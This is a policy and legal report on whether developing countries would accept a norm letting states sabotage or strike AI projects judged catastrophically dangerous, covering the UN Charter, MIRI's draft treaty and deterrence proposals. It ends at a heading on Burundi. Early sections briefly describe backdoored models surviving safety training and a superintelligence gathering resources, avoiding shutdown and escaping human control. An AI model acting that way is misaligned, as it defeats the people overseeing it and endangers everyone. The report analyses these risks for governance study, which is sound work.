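# Would the Global South accept a norm allowing intervention against dangerous AI development?

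## Sovereignty, the use of force, and what it means to accept a norm

Suppose a company is training an AI system in a data centre in one country, and several other governments believe the system could escape human control and endanger people everywhere. They ask the host government to stop the work. It refuses because it doubts the danger, wants the technology, or distrusts the states that are asking. Those states can then drop the matter or take coercive action, meaning pressure without the host's consent. Coercive action ranges from sanctions and export controls, through cyber sabotage, to an air strike on the data centre.

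Some researchers want an AI intervention norm, a shared rule that would let outside states coerce a state or company into stopping AI development that they judge catastrophically dangerous. One draft treaty goes as far as allowing military strikes. No such norm exists today. For one to take hold, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, which diplomats often group together as the Global South, would have to go along with it, or at least not organise against it. They hold about two-thirds of the seats in the UN General Assembly, and many of them have experienced foreign intervention.

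### The fear of catastrophe, and the doubts

Developers train modern AI systems on data, reward the outputs they want and test the result, rather than writing out the behaviour rule by rule, and tests can miss things. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, the international lawyer Masahiro Kurosaki (2026) notes that a model with a backdoor planted by an attacker can behave normally until a trigger appears, and that standard safety training can leave the backdoor in place or even hide it. Researchers who fear a catastrophe worry that similar hidden behaviour could arise by accident in a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. They argue that if such a system had goals its makers did not intend, it would have reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, since both help with almost any goal, and people might be unable to stop it. Borders would offer little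 protection, because software travels over networks and a system that could outwit its developers could probably get past everyone else's defences. A decision by one government or company would therefore put people in every other country at risk.

A host government that refuses to close its data centre will be able to quote reputable scientists, because experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. In 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. An AP (2026) headline about the troubles facing leaders at the UN that September included "runaway AI". Others think the extinction risk is badly exaggerated. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median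 respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, though answers varied widely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control of powerful AI through fairly ordinary means such as audits and monitoring, and warn that restricting who may build it would concentrate power.

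### What the UN Charter allows

Most of the law on an air strike against the data centre is in the United Nations Charter of 1945. Article 2(4) forbids members to use or threaten force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence". Article 2(7) binds only the UN itself, which it keeps out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except for enforcement by the Security Council. Customary law places a matching duty on states not to coerce one another over matters that each may freely decide. Diplomats who invoke "non-intervention" usually have both rules in mind. Which computers a country runs on its own soil looks, at first sight, like a domestic matter.

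The main lawful route to coercion is through the Security Council, under Chapter VII of the Charter. The Council must first determine, under Article 39, that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Council could decide that a training run is one before anyone is harmed. It may then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade and communications, or military action under Article 42. It need not try sanctions first if it considers that they "would be inadequate". Article 25 obliges every member to carry out these decisions. Regional organisations also need the Council's authorisation for enforcement action (Article 53).

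All this takes nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Kurosaki describes the United States as the world's leading AI power. An AI intervention norm that only the Council could enforce might therefore be enforced against a data centre in Kenya or Indonesia but not against one in Texas or Beijing, and perhaps not against one in a country that a permanent member wanted to protect. Vetoes are not rare now. Gaston recounts in *Beyond the Veto* how Russia's veto of 30 October 2026 ended a UN mission in Western Sahara after 35 years.

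Self-defence is the other lawful ground. Article 51 preserves the right "if an armed attack occurs", and customary law extends it to attacks that are about to happen. *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026) sets out the usual standard, the Caroline test, which requires the need for force to be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means". Lawyers who read the test temporally require that the attack be about to happen, while those who read it contextually require only that the defender be facing its last chance to avert the attack. The United States and Israel seemed to rely on the contextual reading when they bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but international lawyers disagreed over whether the facts met even that looser standard.

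A training run fits badly under either reading. Other states fear an accident, not an attack by the host. They could argue that it will be too late to act once the system exists, which is a kind of contextual argument, but there would still be no armed attack. Most lawyers would probably class the strike as preventive force, used against a threat that may arise later, and D'Alessandra treats force without an imminent attack as illegal however real the danger. A good motive would not make the strike legal either. In 2018 the United Kingdom claimed a narrow right to use force without Security Council authorization to relieve extreme humanitarian distress, but D'Alessandra considers that position an outlier among states, and it concerned distress that was already happening.

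International law leaves more room for milder pressure. States may generally refuse to trade with one another, so export controls on chips do not break the ban on force, though the targeted countries often call them unlawful coercion. Sabotage is harder to defend. According to Kurosaki, the African Union's common position, on behalf of 55 states, is that any unauthorised access by one state to computing infrastructure in another is unlawful. Most Western states consider such access a breach of sovereignty only if it causes physical damage, a loss of functionality or interference with government functions. A cyber operation that shut down the data centre would meet both tests. The saboteurs could still plead necessity, but lawyers interpret that plea narrowly and it requires a grave and imminent peril, so the argument would again depend on whether the danger is real.

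If a veto blocks the Security Council, the General Assembly can take up the question under its "Uniting for Peace" resolution, which it adopted in 1950 when the permanent members split over Korea. United Nations University's *Uniting for Peace* (2024) counts eleven emergency special sessions since then, from Suez in 1956 to Ukraine. Any nine Council members, with no veto, or a majority of all UN members can request a session, and the Assembly may then meet within 24 hours. However, it can only recommend action, and the procedure gives it no new powers. Under the resolution, recommendations may extend to armed force "in the case of a breach of the peace or act of aggression" (UN General Assembly, 1950). Training a dangerous AI system would be a threat to the peace at most, and for threats the resolution mentions collective measures but not force.

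UN General Assembly recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. If the developing countries voted together, they could supply nearly all of that majority or prevent others from reaching it.

### Norms, treaties and custom

Political scientists mean something looser by "norm" than lawyers mean by "law". *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) uses the common definition, "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Unlike a habit, a norm carries a sense of *ought*, so when a state breaks one, others disapprove and the state feels obliged to explain itself. The United States explained at length why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, which Finnemore and Sikkink took as evidence that it recognised the emerging norm against mines.

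A treaty binds only the states that join it. If two dozen governments signed a treaty allowing strikes on dangerous AI projects, striking a country outside the treaty would still be unlawful. Customary law can bind states that never signed anything. The UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018) lists two requirements for it, a general practice among states and acceptance of that practice as law. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent. An Assembly resolution cannot create customary law on its own, but it can be evidence of what states accept.

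Under these conclusions, a government that dislikes a new rule has reason to object early. Its silence can count as acceptance if it was able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A state that objects clearly and persistently while the rule is forming is not bound by it. If a large part of the Global South objected, the practice could hardly count as representative, as a customary rule requires.

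Existing custom is also stronger than the frequency of violations might suggest. Kurosaki draws on the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, under which a breach does not by itself weaken a rule, but a claim to be entitled to act that way can. A government that sabotages a foreign data centre and denies it leaves the ban intact, whereas one that claims a right to do so has started to argue for a new rule, and other governments then have to decide how to respond.

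Finnemore and Sikkink found that norms rarely spread quickly until about a third of all states have adopted them. Sixty states supported a ban on anti-personnel mines by May 1997, and 124 did by December. Some states are critical because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them, as a mine ban could not if no mine producers joined. For AI, these are chiefly the countries with the most advanced laboratories, few of which are in the Global South. Developing countries matter more for their numbers and moral standing, and increasingly as hosts of AI development. Finnemore and Sikkink credit South Africa under Nelson Mandela with swaying other states on mines. By January 2026, according to a count that Kurosaki cites, more than 50 countries had national programmes to build AI free of foreign control.

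### Degrees of acceptance

A state can "accept" a norm in several senses. Its government may endorse the norm in words, vote for it, support its use in a real case, or accept its use against itself, which is a lot to ask of any government.

India's record on the responsibility to protect (R2P), the 2005 UN commitment to prevent mass atrocities, shows that a state can accept a norm and still be wary of using force to uphold it. Puri (2009), then India's ambassador to the UN, told the General Assembly that protecting its population was among the foremost duties of every state, and that the 2005 summit had given R2P a "cautious go-ahead". He spent most of the speech on the need for caution. He repeated the words "peaceful means" for emphasis, insisted that any coercion be a last resort that the Security Council weighs case by case, and said that R2P must never become a pretext for unilateral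 action. After the 2011 intervention in Libya, India urged caution about forcible options in Syria, according to *Indian Perspectives on the 'Responsibility to Protect'*. The Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *R2P and India* (2014), which draws on interviews in New Delhi, concluded that India accepted the responsibility but objected to how others carried it out.

Such a dispute does not necessarily weaken a norm. *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) found that norms tend to stay robust when challengers dispute how to apply them, provided the dispute does not become permanent, and tend to weaken when challengers reject their core claims. India's dispute was about application. An AI intervention norm would face both kinds of challenge, since many governments might deny that outsiders should ever have a right to intervene.

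Burundi shows that a government can accept a norm of intervention and still reject its use against itself. It belonged to the African Union, whose founding act permits intervention in a member state in cases of genocide and other grave crimes. In December 2015 the Union's Peace and Security Council proposed to send 5,000 troops there. The government's reply, which Shingiro (2016) passed to the UN in *Letter dated 4 February 2016 from the Permanent Representative of Burundi*, did not attack the principle and even credited the decision with "noble ideas". But the government denied that there was a genocide, called the reports false and said the satellite photographs proved nothing. A government hosting a suspect AI project could say much the same, and the danger in that case could not be photographed.

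### Who the Global South is

No single organisation represents the Global South. About 120 mostly developing states belong to the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), which grew out of the refusal to join either side in the Cold War and issues common positions on sovereignty, force and disarmament. The Group of 77 (G77), which has more than 130 members, negotiates for developing countries at the UN, mainly on economic questions. The African Union represents its 55 member states. BRICS is a bloc of large emerging economies founded by Brazil, Russia, India and China. South Africa joined soon afterwards, and more countries have joined since 2024. Russia and China hold vetoes on the Security Council, and Russia is not usually considered a developing country.

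The memberships overlap, but the members' interests often differ. Iran and the United Arab Emirates both belong to BRICS, yet Iran struck the Emirates when it retaliated for the American and Israeli attack of February 2026. Some governments rely on American protection, while others live under American sanctions. India can hope to build its own advanced AI, but many smaller states will buy or borrow it. Governments split even on a subject as mild as pandemic preparedness. When the General Assembly adopted a declaration on it by 153 votes to three in October 2026, Argentina voted against it with the United States and Israel, and Paraguay abstained (Global Issues, *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus*, 2026).

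Non-intervention is the closest thing Global South states have to a shared creed, largely because of their colonial history. In 1945 much of Africa and Asia was not sovereign. The UN Charter, which bans force between states, also has chapters on dependent territories, and in Article 73 the governing powers accept "as a sacred trust" the well-being of peoples who had not yet attained full self-government. Legal scholars from former colonies have taken such language seriously. Antony Anghie argued in *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005) that European jurists shaped the doctrine of sovereignty partly to justify ruling peoples they classed as uncivilised. To people who know this history, a rule that lets stronger states intervene for everyone's good resembles the arguments once used to justify colonial rule.

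Foreign intervention continued after independence. British, French and Israeli forces attacked Egypt in 1956, and the UN General Assembly called for them to leave in its first emergency session under Uniting for Peace. In 1965 the Assembly, by then full of newly independent states, declared that no state has the right to intervene in another's affairs for any reason. India's attachment to this principle goes back to its first prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. When R2P appeared, many developing countries suspected it was humanitarian intervention under another name, and the American-led war on Iraq in 2003 strengthened that suspicion.

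Global South states have been less absolute about non-intervention in practice than in principle. In 1981 a majority of UN members called an emergency session on Namibia, then occupied by South Africa, and the General Assembly asked for mandatory sanctions and military support for the territory's liberation. *Rising Powers Reluctance India and R2P* points out that India intervened in neighbouring countries during the 1980s.

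## The proposal: a draft treaty that permits strikes on AI projects

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. The book's website includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which gives governments example wording for a worldwide ban. The drafters write that they are "not well-versed in international law" and expect negotiators to rework the text.

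In November 2025 MIRI's governance researchers published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It puts the United States and China in charge but keeps Article XII, which covers the use of force against violators, almost word for word. Both drafts forbid the development of superintelligence, cap the computation used in training, move AI chips into monitored sites and restrict some research.

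### Article XII, step by step

Under *Article XII*, "a State Party may undertake Protective Actions", the draft's term for sabotage, seizures and military strikes against AI projects. Any party may do so alone, without first asking the treaty's council or the UN Security Council. The opening paragraph justifies this as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, arguing that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every party and could arrive too fast for anyone to wait.

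The trigger for a strike is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is pursuing superintelligence, or "imminently intends" to, in breach of the treaty's main articles. Article XII doesn't define credible evidence or name a body to check it beforehand, so the state that wants to strike judges its own intelligence. Governments that remember the American case for invading Iraq in 2003 would probably raise this objection first.

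The evidence also need not show that a developer is trying to build superintelligence, because both drafts presume that unauthorised AI development above the treaty's limits has that aim, whatever the developer says it is for. Scher and colleagues cap a training run at 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of computing work). By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP at about thirty as of 2025.

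At least one developing country has already trained a model above the ceiling. In 2023, a state institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens (word fragments). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the training used about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Few people would say Falcon endangered anyone, but a government that trained a similar model under the agreement would be running a prohibited project.

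Scher and colleagues set the limit so low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2030 would match one of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. The drawback is that the presumption covers many projects that are years behind the leaders.

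Before taking a Protective Action, parties should normally try milder measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. This rule does not apply in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Since the drafters justify pre-emptive action by the speed of AI, an acting state could describe nearly any case as time-sensitive. Article XII also does not specify what a state should do if the Security Council refuses its appeal, so read literally, it allows the state to go ahead.

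The draft treaty permits cyber sabotage, intercepting or seizing chips, military action to disable or destroy AI hardware, and disabling particular facilities. These measures must be necessary and proportionate. Parties must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", and they may not use an action as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime or extracting resources.

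When the action begins, "or as soon as security permits", the acting state must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. The action must end when the treaty's agency certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, when inspectors verify that the hardware has been surrendered or destroyed, or when the acting state decides that the threat has abated. The other parties promise not to treat the action as a provocation or aggression, and not to retaliate.

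Outside scrutiny comes only after a strike, when the data centre has already been destroyed. The treaty's Executive Council reviews each Protective Action, and if it finds one unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can call for sanctions or impose other penalties. Article XII does not require compensation for the victim of a mistake, and states that have not joined the treaty cannot use its complaints procedure. Brazil's 2011 proposal on the use of force, by contrast, called for monitoring during an operation.

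Most arms control treaties do not explicitly threaten force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this in their notes and give two reasons for doing so. First, deterrence is central to their scheme, and clear consequences deter better, especially against leaders who wrongly believe that a hastily built superintelligence would serve them. Second, writing down the power to use force lets negotiators attach conditions to it. The second reason has some merit, since a state that sabotages in secret accepts no conditions.

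Scher and colleagues cite weaker precedents: UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Only the sanctions had clear Security Council authority. Scher and colleagues are right that precedent shows a measure is feasible, but it doesn't show that other governments thought the measure legitimate.

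### From a council of fifteen to a council of two

The two drafts differ most over who would review a strike. The book's version has a fifteen-member Executive Council. The Security Council's five permanent members would each have a seat, and all parties would elect the other ten members, spread fairly across regions. Each member would have one vote, a majority would decide, and nobody would have a veto. If the parties divided the ten elected seats among regions as the UN does for the Security Council, Africa, the Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean would hold seven of them. With China, they could condemn a strike by eight votes to seven. The council would report on each action to a yearly conference of all parties.

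In the revised version the council "initially consists of" the United States and China, which decide by consensus, so it could not find against an American strike unless the United States agreed. The revision also removes the conference of all parties, and the council no longer has to report to anyone. The two countries can amend the agreement by themselves. Other members can make recommendations, but the council need not adopt them. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects who holds power over AI and that a small council can act quickly. They expect the council to add members, but only states with significant power or special leverage over AI.

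The treaty would be hard to leave. A state that wants to withdraw must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After withdrawing, it "remains subject to Protective Actions".

MIRI has not softened the proposal in 2026. In its May summary, it describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China, and envisions the two countries reaching a deal first, then bringing in others and persuading the holdouts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a version of the agreement in conference proceedings in July, and repeat in the abstract that the political will for it does not yet exist.

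Poorer countries that joined would get technical help and access to the coalition's computing clusters for useful purposes, and richer members would pay a share of the costs, according to a MIRI post about states that stay outside the agreement. Countries that refused would lose access to AI chips, have their AI services blacklisted and face sabotage of prohibited research. MIRI cites the treatment of North Korea and Iran as examples to learn from. Only members could own large numbers of AI chips, so a country with ambitions in AI would have to choose between supervised access and almost none.

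### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The other main proposal can work without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each major power warns its rivals that it will sabotage any AI project that threatens its survival. A project could do so by giving a rival crushing military superiority or by escaping the rival's control. No power attempts such a project because each expects the others to sabotage it.

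Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states should escalate their threats gradually, starting with mild interference, and keep talking about where the red lines are. Their clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and design their successors. They hope deterrence will lead to inspections and in time to enforceable agreements, since no state will accept a halt it cannot check.

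Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, analyse a similar "Threat of Sabotage" scenario and are unsure that it would remain stable. States would have to be able to see each other's progress and interfere with it before a rival could break out. Security at AI companies would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, but weak enough for foreign governments to spy on them. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high, and they point out that two countries that no longer feared each other might still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons.

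Other critics doubt that the threats would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argue that a state loses as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. David Abecassis, one of the drafters of the MIRI agreement, thinks that a recursion could run its course in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals cannot see each other's AI progress well enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence fails if even one important government has not understood the threat. It also predicts that better hardware and algorithms would make any such regime temporary.

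Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections suggest a recursion would take months or years, that threats can work without exact red lines, and that even a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its project. They also contend that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopted their proposals. That last reply is fair, but it defends MAIM only as better than an unmanaged race, which is a low standard. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) rejects deterrence altogether. The essay argues that some powerful people want superintelligence too much for threats to stop them, so a coalition like the wartime Allies must make building it impossible. This is in tension with the notes to Article XII, which give deterrence as the reason for spelling out the use of force.

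The RAND researchers also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that seeking total dominance through superintelligence is the coercive act, and that sabotage is self-defence. They expect norms to become "more accepting" of disruption as security experts grasp what superintelligence would mean. That forecast bears on this report's question, but it concerns the officials of great powers. Apart from China, the only developing country in their essay is Iran, whose nuclear programme they use to illustrate pre-emption.

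Deterrence would also do little to create a rule. Hendrycks and Khoja note that it can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage, but a state that hides its role is not claiming a right to commit sabotage.

### Self-defence before an attack

Both MIRI drafts rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and the usual dispute about that article is how early a state may act. Bethlehem (2012), formerly the British Foreign Office's chief lawyer, notes that some people think the article requires an actual attack and that successive British governments have disagreed. Weise (2010) concluded that self-defence, as lawyers then interpreted it, did not allow states to destroy nuclear facilities, and urged them to reinterpret it. The case for striking an AI project is weaker than the case for striking a bomb programme, because the project's owner may intend no harm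 to anyone. The drafters call their strikes "pre-emptive", though most would be preventive, meaning that they would target threats that are not yet imminent.

In 2004 and 2005, the UN debated whether states may use force against threats that are not yet imminent. A panel that Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed after the Iraq war accepted force against an imminent attack. For more distant threats, it told states to take their evidence to the Security Council rather than act alone, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all." The Non-Aligned Movement took a stricter view than the panel, answering in 2005 that Article 51 is restrictive and that nobody should rewrite or reinterpret it. Its summits have since repeated this position, which rules out Weise's reinterpretation.

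Individual members are less consistent. In February 2019 India bombed what it called a terrorist training camp at Balakot in Pakistan, and described the raid as a "non-military preemptive action". Pakistan rejected India's account and sent its own aircraft across the Line of Control the next day. In 2021 Indian diplomats told a UN meeting that a state may have to strike first when a non-state group in another country is about to attack. India's argument concerns armed groups that intend to attack, so it offers little support to a state that fears a laboratory accident.

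### "Unwilling or unable"

Article XII covers private companies as well as governments, and a contested doctrine allows force against private groups. According to Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (2023), the doctrine applies when a non-state group has carried out an armed attack and the country where it is based is unwilling or unable to deal with it. The attacked state may then use force there without that country's consent. The United States relied on the doctrine when it killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011.

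A host government that declines to close a dangerous AI project is unwilling. But the company has attacked nobody, so the first condition is not met. Stretching the doctrine to cover this case would require treating the risk itself as the attack.

Terranova was concerned with terrorists who might use AI as a weapon, but her worry about the word "unable" also applies to companies that lose control of it. One sign that a state is unable to deal with a terrorist group is that it lacks the resources, and the least-developed countries have the fewest resources for dealing with AI. She predicts that the doctrine would fall hardest on them and recommends dropping "unable" from it. A government with no AI specialists could not tell whether a training run in its data centre was dangerous, let alone prove that it was safe.

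Many developing countries have been targets of this doctrine. Terranova's earliest example is a letter of April 1980 in which South Africa's apartheid government justified attacks on Namibian independence fighters in Zambia as "protective action". The Security Council condemned South Africa within days. The MIRI drafters presumably chose nearly the same term without knowing this history, but a Zambian or Namibian diplomat might know it.

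Latin American governments have been the most vocal opponents. Elena Chachko and Ashley Deeks, in *Which States Support the "Unwilling and Unable" Test?* (2016), listed Cuba, Ecuador and Venezuela among the open objectors, along with Syria, where other states were then using the doctrine to justify force against Islamic State. Brazil told a UN group on cyber security in 2021 that only an armed attack by a state, or one attributable to a state, triggers the right of self-defence. Mexico organised the 2021 meeting at which India spoke, largely because it feared that loose claims of self-defence were weakening the Charter. In 2018 the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States complained that governments were mostly reporting their use of force against terrorists to the Security Council after the fact. Article XII would invite the same complaint, since it provides for a public statement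 "as soon as security permits".

Turkey has used the argument to justify operations in Iraq. India accepts a version that requires repeated attacks by the group and active support from the host state, so it too would exclude an AI company.

### Necessity

A state can also admit that it broke a rule and plead that it had no choice. Neither MIRI draft relies on this plea, though it suits the fear of an accident better than self-defence does because it doesn't require an attacker. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state.

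The most encouraging precedent is Britain's response to an oil spill in 1967, when the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Cornwall outside British waters. After other methods had failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn off the oil, and nobody protested. But the ship was already a wreck, no one was aboard, and the bombs did not fall on any country's land.

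Experts' disagreement about AI also weakens the plea. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's claim that ecological necessity justified abandoning a dam project on the Danube. The court accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but found that the dangers Hungary described were uncertain. The AI researchers' median estimate of 5 or 10 per cent in the 2024 survey falls far short of certainty.

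The Commission also ruled out necessity as an excuse for violating peremptory norms, the few rules that no state may set aside. Its leading example is the ban on aggression. Necessity might therefore excuse a cyber operation below the level of force, or a breach of a trade agreement, but probably not an air strike. Even if the plea succeeds, the state may still owe compensation.

Developing countries have said much less about necessity than about self-defence. Argentina pleaded necessity after its economic collapse in 2001, when foreign investors sued over its emergency measures. NAM's position rules out necessity as a justification for force, since the movement recognises only self-defence and action by the Security Council.

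*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues from the precautionary principle and the right to life that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI's extinction risk, even without scientific certainty. If this is right, a state hosting a dangerous AI project breaks international law by ignoring the risk, and other states might respond with countermeasures such as suspending trade commitments. Because countermeasures may not involve force, the argument supports the milder measures in Article XII but not strikes.

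### States outside the treaty

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty binds only the states that join it, and Article 35 adds that an outsider must accept any obligation expressly in writing. Members can agree not to sell chips to an outsider, because each was already free to refuse the sale. But they cannot authorize one another to bomb it, because none of them had that right before signing and they cannot waive the outsider's protection under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter.

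The promise that a strike is not aggression also binds only the parties who make it. A strike on a country outside the treaty would still be an armed attack, and that country could lawfully defend itself and ask its allies to help. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' Charter duties override their duties under any other treaty. If the strike amounted to aggression, the clause permitting it would probably also be void, because the Vienna Convention nullifies treaties that conflict with a peremptory norm.

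The drafts are unclear on this point. MIRI's summary describes Article XII as authorising action in one place and as acknowledging "the right of states" to take it in another. A treaty can authorise force only among states that consent to it, whereas acknowledging a right implies that it already exists against all states, including those that haven't signed. That claim again depends on reinterpreting Article 51, which some governments refuse to do.

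Consent gives the treaty a firmer basis among its own members. A government that ratified Article XII would have agreed in advance to strikes on its own territory, much as African states agreed to possible intervention when they joined the African Union. Lawyers disagree about whether such advance consent still holds if the government objects at the time of the strike. The withdrawal clause is harder to justify by consent, because a state that has left is no longer a member, and the Vienna Convention generally frees it from future obligations under the treaty.

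The scheme also depends on pressuring reluctant countries to join. If inducements fail, MIRI's post recommends trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans for countries with many advanced chips. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids a treaty that a state signed under an unlawful threat of force. At the drafting conference, African, Asian and Latin American states tried to extend the article to economic and political pressure. Western governments resisted, and the conference settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure. Sanctions would therefore not void a signature, but many of the governments MIRI hopes to recruit have regarded such pressure as illegitimate since 1969.

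The Security Council could remove most of these difficulties by adopting the treaty's rules in a resolution under Chapter VII. The United States and China, which MIRI puts in charge, would need at least four votes from the ten elected members and no veto from Britain, France or Russia.

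## The African Union's right to intervene in its own members

African governments have already signed a treaty that lets other countries send troops onto their territory against their will. At a summit in Lomé in July 2000, the leaders of the Organisation of African Unity (OAU) adopted the Constitutive Act of the African Union, the body that replaced the OAU two years later. Article 4(h) sets out "the right of the Union to intervene in a Member State" in "grave circumstances, namely: war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity". The Assembly, made up of all the members' heads of state or government, decides whether to intervene.

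The neighbouring clauses keep most of the old protection against interference. Members may not use force against one another (Article 4(f)) or interfere in one another's internal affairs (Article 4(g)), so only the Union has the right to intervene. Article XII of the MIRI drafts, by contrast, would let any party strike by itself. The Union's Assembly decides by consensus or, failing that, by two-thirds of all members, so 19 of the 55 can block an intervention. Under Article 4(j), a government may also ask the Union to intervene.

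### From non-interference to "non-indifference"

The founders of the Organisation of African Unity (OAU) met in 1963, when many of their states were only a few years old, and made non-interference one of the organisation's first principles. Members rarely criticised what their neighbours did at home. When Tanzania invaded Uganda and drove out the dictator Idi Amin in 1979, several governments objected to the invasion after years of near silence about Amin's killings.

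The genocide in Rwanda made that silence hard to defend. In about a hundred days in 1994, extremists from the Hutu majority killed some 800,000 people, mostly Tutsi. During the killing, the UN Security Council voted to cut its peacekeeping force from about 2,500 to 270, and the OAU let the government responsible take Rwanda's seat at its June summit. *Rwanda: The Preventable Genocide*, the report of a panel appointed by the OAU, condemned both organisations days before the Lomé summit. African leaders could conclude from it that sovereignty should not shield mass murder, and that they could not count on the Security Council to stop it.

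*The African Union and coercive diplomacy* (Wilén and Williams, 2018) describes the negotiations over Article 4(h) as long and controversial. It reports that the Union's unofficial slogan for the change was from "non-intervention" to "non-indifference".

### The 2003 amendment

Less than three years later, in 2003, the Assembly approved a protocol to widen the article. Muammar Gaddafi's Libya had asked for changes to the Act. The protocol would add "a serious threat to legitimate order" to the three crimes. The Union could then intervene to restore peace and stability, on the recommendation of the fifteen elected members of its Peace and Security Council.

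The protocol does not explain what makes an order legitimate. Evarist Baimu and Kathryn Sturman, writing in the *African Security Review* that year, asked whether the Union was shifting from human security to regime security. Governments or their allies commit most genocides, so the original article protects people from their rulers. A threat to legitimate order is more likely to come from rebels, mutinous soldiers or protesters, and presidents could use the new words to call in each other's armies against them. The words might also help an elected government overthrown by soldiers, but the leaders deciding whether to intervene would include several who had themselves come to power in coups.

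The amendment needs ratification by two-thirds of the members and, as the legal scholar Svicevic notes, is not yet in force. It still shows that a short list of triggers for intervention may grow, which matters to any government asked to accept a narrow AI intervention norm.

### Approval "after the fact"

Article 4(h) does not mention the UN Security Council, whose authorisation regional bodies need under the UN Charter. According to Wilén and Williams, the Union's lawyers claimed to have broken new legal ground, though the article appears to contradict the Charter. In *La compatibilité de l'article 4(h) de l'Acte constitutif de l'Union africaine*, Mpunga Biayi and Badinga Citala argue from the article's wording and origins that the Union's founders never meant to challenge the UN system.

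In March 2005, African governments replied to the report of Kofi Annan's panel with *The Common African Position on the Proposed Reform of the United Nations* (African Union, 2005), known as the Ezulwini Consensus. They agreed that regional organisations should intervene with the Security Council's approval, but said that in urgent cases the Council could give it "after the fact", because the Council is often far from the conflict. There was a precedent in Liberia, where the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) sent troops into the civil war in 1990 without the Council's authorisation and the Council commended it afterwards.

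The governments were much stricter about intervention by anyone else. They warned against using the duty to protect civilians as a "pretext" to undermine sovereignty, and they wanted to ban all force outside Article 51 of the Charter and Article 4(h) of their own Act. Read literally, this would ban even force authorised by the Security Council, which the governments accept a few paragraphs earlier. They also asked for a definition of the "collective danger" that would justify collective action, a request that an AI intervention norm would revive.

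African governments also did not trust the Security Council as it stood. They demanded at least two permanent African seats with a veto, and five non-permanent seats. They opposed the veto in principle but wanted it for Africa as long as others had it. They took this position into the negotiations at the UN summit later that year, where many of them supported R2P.

### Burundi, 2015 to 2016

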